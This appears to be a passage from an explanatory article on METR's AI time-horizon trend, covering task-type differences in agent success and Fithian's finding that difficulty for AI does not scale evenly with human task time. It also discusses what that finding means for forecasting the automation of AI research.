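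Whether an AI system completes a task depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A forecast of when AI will take over AI research needs a trend for this kind of judgement. The main horizon series provides little evidence of one, because METR built it from tasks that a program can score.

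Hours are also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

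This could explain some of the apparent speed-up, because the best models were passing through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. It can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past 30 minutes, and from there to Opus 4.6 the horizon still doubled about every 100 days, or about every 145 days on the most pessimistic analysis of Opus 4.6. If Fithian is right, though, a straight line on METR's chart doesn't mean that AI ability has grown at a constant rate. The forecaster then has to decide whether to project hours or difficulty, because the same data produce a different curve for each.
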